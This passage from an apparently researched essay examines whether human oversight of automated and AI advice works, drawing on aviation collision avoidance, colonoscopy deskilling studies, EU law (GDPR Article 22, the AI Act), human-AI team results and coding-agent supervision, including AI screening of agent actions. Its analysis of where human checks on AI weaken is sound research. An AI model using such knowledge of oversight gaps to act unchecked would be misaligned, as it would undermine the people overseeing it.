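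The rules at the time didn't clearly settle whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) quotes a spokesman for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, as saying that the pilot in command had full authority to choose how to avoid a collision. A Russian government spokesman said that Russian rules gave pilots the same authority, and that most domestic Russian aircraft didn't have TCAS, so their pilots were used to following controllers. The German broadcaster DW quotes a speaker as saying that pilots would always have obeyed TCAS if a document had told them to, but that no such document existed.

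FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found ICAO's rules ambiguous, which had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. The investigators also criticized the Swiss air traffic service at length, so the accident wasn't only a dispute over authority.

Law was already preparing safety advice for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, when the collision happened. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) describes seven incidents. In five, crews responded poorly to the system's instructions and made the situation less safe. In one of these five, a controller had told an aircraft to do the opposite of what the system instructed. In the other two incidents, crews followed the instructions accurately and improved safety. Law concluded that all crews should follow the system's instructions.

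ICAO later made explicit that pilots must now follow the system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the flight path of an aircraft that has reported such an instruction. Once the conflict is over, the crew goes back to following the controller.

This is delegation in the full sense, because regulators chose it deliberately, set its terms and could revoke it. It covers only one vertical maneuver, usually lasting less than a minute. The reason for removing the crew's discretion is unusually strong, because a pilot who overrules the system for what seems a good reason can fly toward an aircraft whose pilot is obeying it. Most advice doesn't carry this risk. A hospital that rejects its advisor's ranking doesn't endanger another hospital that accepted its own.

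### Safer flights and the cost of practice

Flying became much safer over the decades as airlines automated their cockpits. Automation very likely helped, as did better engines, weather forecasting and training. Passengers can be safer overall even with pilots who fly less well by hand, if automation prevents many ordinary mistakes but makes a few rare emergencies harder to handle.

An airline that wants to preserve those skills therefore has to accept some risk. Pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22", because turning the automation off raised their workload and made them more likely to stray from the assigned path, while leaving it on let their skills decay. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand, in fairly good weather. They set the flight director incorrectly, turned it off when they noticed, and landed so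 slowly and nose-high that the tail struck the runway. The investigators blamed the accident partly on inadequate manual skill, which more hand-flown approaches like this one might have improved.

Pilots can practice in simulators without this risk. After the Air France 447 crash, BEA made 41 recommendations, several on training. US rules now require airline pilots to practice stall recovery, unreliable airspeed and manual arrivals in a simulator. The studies of recent practice give some reason to expect that this helps with handling. There is less reason to expect that it helps with diagnosis. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practiced with puzzling readings did no better, and they suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

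BEA had a similar concern, because pilots in a simulator often know roughly what is about to happen. An instructor can vary the exercise and keep it secret, but can't rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of. For extreme situations, Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Fatal accidents are now so rare that the accident record would take many years to show whether the new training works.

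Some manufacturers and airlines would like to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise while the other rests. A study published in 2025 by EASA, the European aviation regulator, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Air France 447 gives some support to both sides. Two pilots failed to save the aircraft, and confusion between them made things worse. But the second copilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, and a pilot flying alone would have had nobody to do that.

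### Why aviation is a favorable case

Pilots, airlines and passengers nearly all want a flight to arrive safely and roughly on time. A collision-avoidance system only has to keep two aircraft apart, so its designers don't have to decide what people should value in life. An AI advisor that helps a hospital choose between repairing a leaking roof and buying a faster scanner has to weigh competing goals, and two hospitals could reasonably want different answers.

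Pilots also find out quickly whether they have flown well. An examiner can measure a pilot's errors in feet and knots, which is how researchers could detect the loss of skill. It would be much harder to test whether a committee had become worse at choosing equipment. The members might disagree about the right choice, and changes in prices, patients and staff would complicate comparisons with earlier years.

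When an aircraft crashes, public investigators try to establish the cause without assigning blame. Searchers took 23 months to find Air France 447's flight recorders, 3,900 meters under the Atlantic. The recorders held 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of cockpit audio. Investigators at BEA compared these with each pilot's training history, including individual simulator sessions, and published their findings. If the hospital's generator failed because the advisor had left it off the list, an investigator would have the list and the minutes of a unanimous vote, but no record of whether anyone had opened the attachments.

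## Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have a clearer measure of their work than most doctors. These doctors, called endoscopists, guide a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can now analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen, so researchers can check whether doctors who get used to these marks find fewer adenomas without them.

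### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

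| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). It fell at all four centers, and only four endoscopists improved. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

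### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. To do that, the researchers would have needed similar clinics that didn't use AI during the same winter. Switching the system on and off by day doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only the AI's effect on that day, and every doctor had already been exposed to it.

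Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. But the doctors were no longer doing screening examinations, so their total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each intestine, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

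The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. But they couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

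Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate might vary by 8 percent or more by chance in such a small dataset. This is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, who averaged 76 examinations each, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall across all 1,443. The center with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest drop, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good autumn there may have exaggerated the drop. That could help explain why rates fell more at some centers than at others, but it less easily explains why they fell at all four.

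*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Yet the average number of adenomas also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This number varies more from patient to patient, so the study had less power to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so if the doctors were missing more growths, these were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

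Osmani also doubted that anyone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and Romańczyk may agree. They told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", and they suggest in their paper that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

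### Norway and Japan

The closest study to a replication found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimeters or more.

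| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any effect of AI on unaided work might therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to find adenomas.

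The difference could have other causes. The experienced Norwegian doctors did not find more polyps with the AI on than with it off, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, which may be the ones the Polish doctors got worse at finding.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists at a center with AI in half of its examination units. Over three years, adenoma detection without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. But ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill. The patients may also have differed, since doctors found invasive cancer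 in 1.8 percent of those examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this difference mainly to factors they hadn't measured, and they urge caution about their result.

These studies give little reason to think that a few months of working with AI does lasting harm to an experienced endoscopist's skill. Doctors may well pay less attention when the AI is off, but only the Polish study found this.

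There is hardly any direct evidence from other specialties. Of the studies Sánchez selected after searching four medical databases in the summer of 2026, only the Polish one tested doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Doctors may lose more skill with longer exposure. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

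### The loss against the gain

Even if the Polish loss is real, patients could still be better off with AI. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which Repici and colleagues found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 points. Suppose a clinic's AI is absent in a share $x$ of procedures. The clinic gains 14.4 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, so it breaks even when

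$$14.4(1-x) = 6.0x, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{14.4}{20.4} \approx 0.71$$

On these figures, the AI would have to be absent in about 70 percent of procedures before the loss outweighed the gain.

This is only a rough guide, because the two studies started from different baselines. Without AI, doctors in the trial found adenomas in 40.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent in Poland, so the same proportional improvement would be worth fewer points there. Other estimates of the gain are also smaller. Keeping the loss at 6 points gives these results:

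| Estimate of the gain | Gain with AI on | Break-even share without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repici's trial, in points | 14.4 | 71% |
| Repici's relative gain of 30 percent, applied to the Polish baseline | 8.5 | 59% |
| Average of 20 randomized trials | 8.1 | 57% |
| The same average, if using AI had already lowered unaided detection by 6 points | 2.1 | 26% |

The last row is based on a suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors in a trial often alternate between working with and without AI. If this makes them less careful when they work without it, the trial compares the AI with doctors performing below their usual level, and the gain from AI looks larger than it is.

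Some trials found no clear gain from AI. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, experienced endoscopists detected adenomas in 44 percent of patients with AI and 43 percent without it. If the AI adds nothing, any loss of unaided skill makes patients worse off. Repici's trial found a gain, but it came mostly from adenomas smaller than 10 millimeters, and the trial didn't measure how many cancers the AI prevented.

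Still, a clinic that buys such a system will probably leave it on except when it breaks down. Its average patient would then benefit under every assumption in the table. As with cockpit automation, average outcomes can improve while outcomes get worse in the rare cases when the system fails.

### Never learning the skill

The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived, but a trainee who starts with AI may never learn to. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) calls this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, and also describes mis-skilling, in which a trainee picks up the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling may be harder to detect than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with.

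In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that endoscopists who use AI wait for its marks instead of searching systematically. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the image when the AI was on. Trainees who work this way might never develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists.

The few studies of trainees are more reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. Perhaps the AI's marks had taught them what to look for. But the study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. The less experienced Norwegians didn't get worse either, though they had all performed at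 least 100 colonoscopies before the study. They also gained well over a year of experience between the first phase and the last, so one might have expected them to improve.

The best experiment on learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study conducted at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

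The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. Experts may therefore also fail to learn new skills when they use AI.

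Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
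| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or capable programmers to begin with. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

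Two other studies fit this pattern. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when it was cheaper to ask, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was taken away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to elite contests. These contests ban AI, so they may select people who practice with it without letting it do the work. Both results are correlations, and may be because struggling learners ask for more help.

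An employer may not notice any of this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current measurements of AI adoption are much better at capturing how people use existing skills than whether they are forming new ones. A manager looking at the finished Trio tasks would have seen no sign that the programmers with AI had learned less. All of them completed the second task, while four of those without AI ran out of time.

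### Skills for catching a wrong recommendation

People can lose some skills without losing control over their decisions. An accountant who can no longer do long division still controls her accounts if she can tell when a total looks wrong. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists who leave some of the searching to AI may spend more effort on exposing the whole surface of the intestine and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable, performing poorly or misleading.

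When the AI leaves an adenoma unmarked, the endoscopist gets no prompt to look for it, like the breast-screening readers whose AI missed some cancers. She will find it only by searching for herself, and that ability seems to have weakened in Poland.

An invented example shows how such a loss could go unnoticed. Suppose that the AI marks 90 out of 100 adenomas, and the doctor used to spot 7 of the 10 it misses. If her own detection falls by a fifth, as in Poland, she will spot between 5 and 6 of them. Together they will still find more than 95 of the 100, compared with 97 before. The clinic would hardly notice the change, even though the number of adenomas that both miss has risen by about half.

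In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap between programmers who worked with AI and those who worked without it was on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. The researchers left code-writing questions out of the quiz, partly because anyone can look up syntax. Someone who supervises an AI doesn't need to remember every command, but she must be able to recognize code that doesn't work.

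People may also disagree with an AI less often over time without losing any skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported at first, but 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. A hospital can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. It would also need to know how well its radiologists read scans without the AI.

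Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the system off. The committee that approves its advisor's rankings could similarly rank a few requests itself before it sees the advisor's list. It would have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate to measure its performance, but its members would at least keep practicing how to compare different kinds of requests, such as repairing a leaking roof and buying a faster scanner.

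Such practice works only if people do it unaided. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. The Polish clinics avoided this problem because their system switched off automatically.

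## Does giving a human the last word keep the human in charge?

Regular practice with the AI switched off helps people stay able to disagree with it, but laws and company policies usually require only that a person make the final decision or be able to reverse it. The hospital committee meets that requirement even in the year when nobody opens the attachments.

### When a score is already a decision

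Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. An organization may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

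The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by paying somebody to sign each refusal that its computer produces. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to show her the information it held and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

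The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that a score this decisive is itself an automated decision, even though the bank sends the refusal. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal to the applicant, because SCHUFA wouldn't count as the decision-maker and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions applies, and the CJEU left the German court to check whether German law provided one.

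In effect, the judgment looks at real rather than formal authority. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets it to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff almost always followed the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that this conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding. A lender whose staff often approved applicants with low scores might therefore fall outside Article 22. The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

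It also treats agreement as reliance, although a loan officer may read every file and still agree with the score. This simplification may be reasonable for credit, where the score often summarizes most of what the bank knows. It would work less well for a doctor who examines the patient and then agrees with the AI.

Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the member states' first compromise draft left that change out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their full position in October 2026 and that negotiations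 can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. The current Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems used in education, asylum and criminal justice, and those that assess creditworthiness. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar.

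The overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that a developer has to make awareness possible, but nobody has to show that the overseers rely on the system less. The evidence gives little reason to expect that awareness is enough. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its false instructions, and 20 hours of training in AI didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice.

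Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the wrong party. Much of this bias comes from working conditions, such as how many cases a person has to review and what happens to her if she disagrees with the AI. The organization using the AI controls those conditions. The Act requires it to choose competent overseers, but places the duty concerning automation bias on the developer alone. Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because a regulator trying to prove that an official deferred too much would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown.

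The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but the pairs sat together. Separate checks should work better, although each person may still count on the other to be careful. Governments can drop the requirement for police, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

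None of these duties is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 statement from the member states' governments. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 27, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

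The two laws probably wouldn't affect the hospital committee. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, and a ranking of scanners and roof repairs isn't about any individual. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include ranking equipment for a budget.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that rules like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they can't. If so, the policies make a faulty algorithm look legitimate without making it safer. They also remove a reason to refuse it, because an agency can answer every worry about errors or discrimination by saying that an official makes the final decision.

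In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants read the case files of defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. If a court adopted such a score expecting judges to correct its biases, the judges' decisions could become more biased instead.

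*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that human oversight may create an illusion of control and make individual overseers scapegoats for failures that designers or organizations caused. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day is unlikely to catch a bad one, but she may be blamed for it because she signed it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human oversight as quickly becoming the default answer for AI in US government.

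Green's argument is strong where human checks have no real effect, but the evidence that this happens is uneven. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, while much of the remaining literature is conceptual. People also catch some errors, and Shaw and Nave's participants caught more when they were given pay and feedback. Even a weak legal duty can give people something to enforce. In the SCHUFA case, the woman used Article 22 to demand an explanation, a legal ground she would otherwise have lacked.

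Effective oversight may depend heavily on whether overseers want to do the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists motivation as a condition of effective oversight, along with understanding the system and having the power to change what happens. The AI Act covers understanding and power in some detail, but it can do little to keep overseers from getting bored.

### Do people improve on the advice?

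*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This contradicts what supporters of human oversight often assume, that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone.

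People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images. The experiments used AI systems that are now several years old. Newer systems outperform people at more tasks, so if the pattern holds, adding a person may make the results worse more often.

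In the best-known example, the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the model alone scored 92 percent, while physicians who could consult it scored only 76. But the cases were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to record, which a physician in a clinic has to do herself.

Later trials were more favorable to doctors. In a review of this work, Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that the gains may depend more on training or a structured way of working with the AI than on access to a model. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested one such structure with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first, against 75 percent for those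 with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which wasn't significantly different from either group that used it.

So doctors can learn to use good advice. But this trial doesn't show that doctors using the AI are more accurate than the AI alone, and someone looking only at the scores could reasonably ask why the doctors are needed.

### Fewer readings, more cancers

The same question comes up in breast screening, where the evidence for AI is much stronger. In Sweden's screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see spots that the AI had marked as suspicious. Sánchez reports the results:

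| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Each group had roughly 53,000 women, and AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers. Some of these may never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. The small difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI-supported readers were missing many more dangerous tumors.

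MASAI is good evidence for a division of labor in which a person still looks at every mammogram. But if the AI can tell which mammograms need only one reader, perhaps it can also tell which need none. Eye care has a precedent. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that detects eye disease with no specialist reviewing its results. The system caught 87.2 percent of cases of the disease, correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without it, and met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

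This argument gets stronger as advisors improve, as in the invented example of a person who would have done better by always following a good advisor. In general, suppose an advisor is wrong in a share $r$ of cases. A human reviewer puts right a share $a$ of its wrong recommendations and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. Her last word improves accuracy only if

$$ar > b(1-r), \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-r}{r}$$

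| Advisor's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to correct a wrong recommendation than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people were only about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer from the chatbot as a right one. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, they would have been more accurate than the chatbot only if the chatbot was wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

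A reviewer can reach a high ratio by intervening rarely. If she corrects just a tenth of the errors but spoils only one right recommendation in 1,000, her ratio is 100, and she is worth having even when the advisor errs only 1 percent of the time. Such a reviewer would let nearly everything through and stop only what is plainly wrong, such as a budget with no money for the failing generator. But she would have to stay alert through hundreds of good recommendations for each one she stops, which people are bad at.

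Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI does well on common cases and badly on rare ones, so automating the routine work leaves doctors with only the hardest diagnoses while their expertise fades. In 1983, Bainbridge made much the same point about factory operators. A radiologist who saw only the mammograms that an AI couldn't settle would see very few ordinary ones, so she would have to judge the unusual ones against her memory of what ordinary ones look like.

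Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a chance to state their case and contest the outcome, which they might value even if the machine was right.

### Approving the work of coding agents

Software developers already supervise coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. By default, an agent may ask for permission before each step that could do damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the common term "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision, and "on the loop" for one who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. It warns that a person in the loop ends up rubber-stamping decisions when there are too many to approve.

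Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found developers moving from approving to watching as they gained experience with its agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next.)

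Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. The interruptions support this, and a developer who watches the whole task may well notice more than one who clicks "approve" 50 times. But not every interruption catches an error. Users may interrupt because they have changed their minds, or because they now give the agent harder work. The comparison is also between different people, and those who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the agent from the start.

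Individual approvals may not have been much of a check anyway. *Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 Anthropic engineering post, says that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so careful and careless users alike would be expected to approve most of them. Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This may be safer than having a tired person click through requests, but it also makes weak human oversight a reason to have less of it.

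A person who supervises an agent less closely also depends on it to raise problems. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. That is reassuring if Claude asks at the right moments, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people still do a good deal. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is more involvement than approval, because steering requires a view of what the code should do. However, the figure covers everything from rewriting half the change to adding one instruction, so it indicates how often the AI needed people but not how much control they had. Developers can also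 run the code to see whether it works, a check that most overseers lack.

### Four remedies and their costs

Instead of removing the reviewer, an organization can try to make her better at reviewing. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this.

The most obvious remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves. The extra step didn't make them slower, which surprised the researchers. In Everett's trial, too, clinicians who went first did no better than those who saw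 the AI's opinion first.

The main benefit may therefore be independence more than accuracy, because people keep practicing and the organization gets a record of what they would have decided alone. The hospital committee would need time to study some of the requests properly before seeing the ranking.

Other designs slow people down or make them ask for the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had about 200 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to click to see the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to choose first and could then revise. All three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but each group still followed some.

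The participants disliked the designs that worked best. This is a serious problem for a company that sells an AI advisor, since its customers could switch to one that doesn't make them wait. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

Planting errors gives reviewers something to find. Airports, for example, insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tell the screeners afterwards whether they caught the fakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested a version of this on 24 people running a simulated process plant. The half who saw the automated aid make a few mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but not completely, and the training didn't reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

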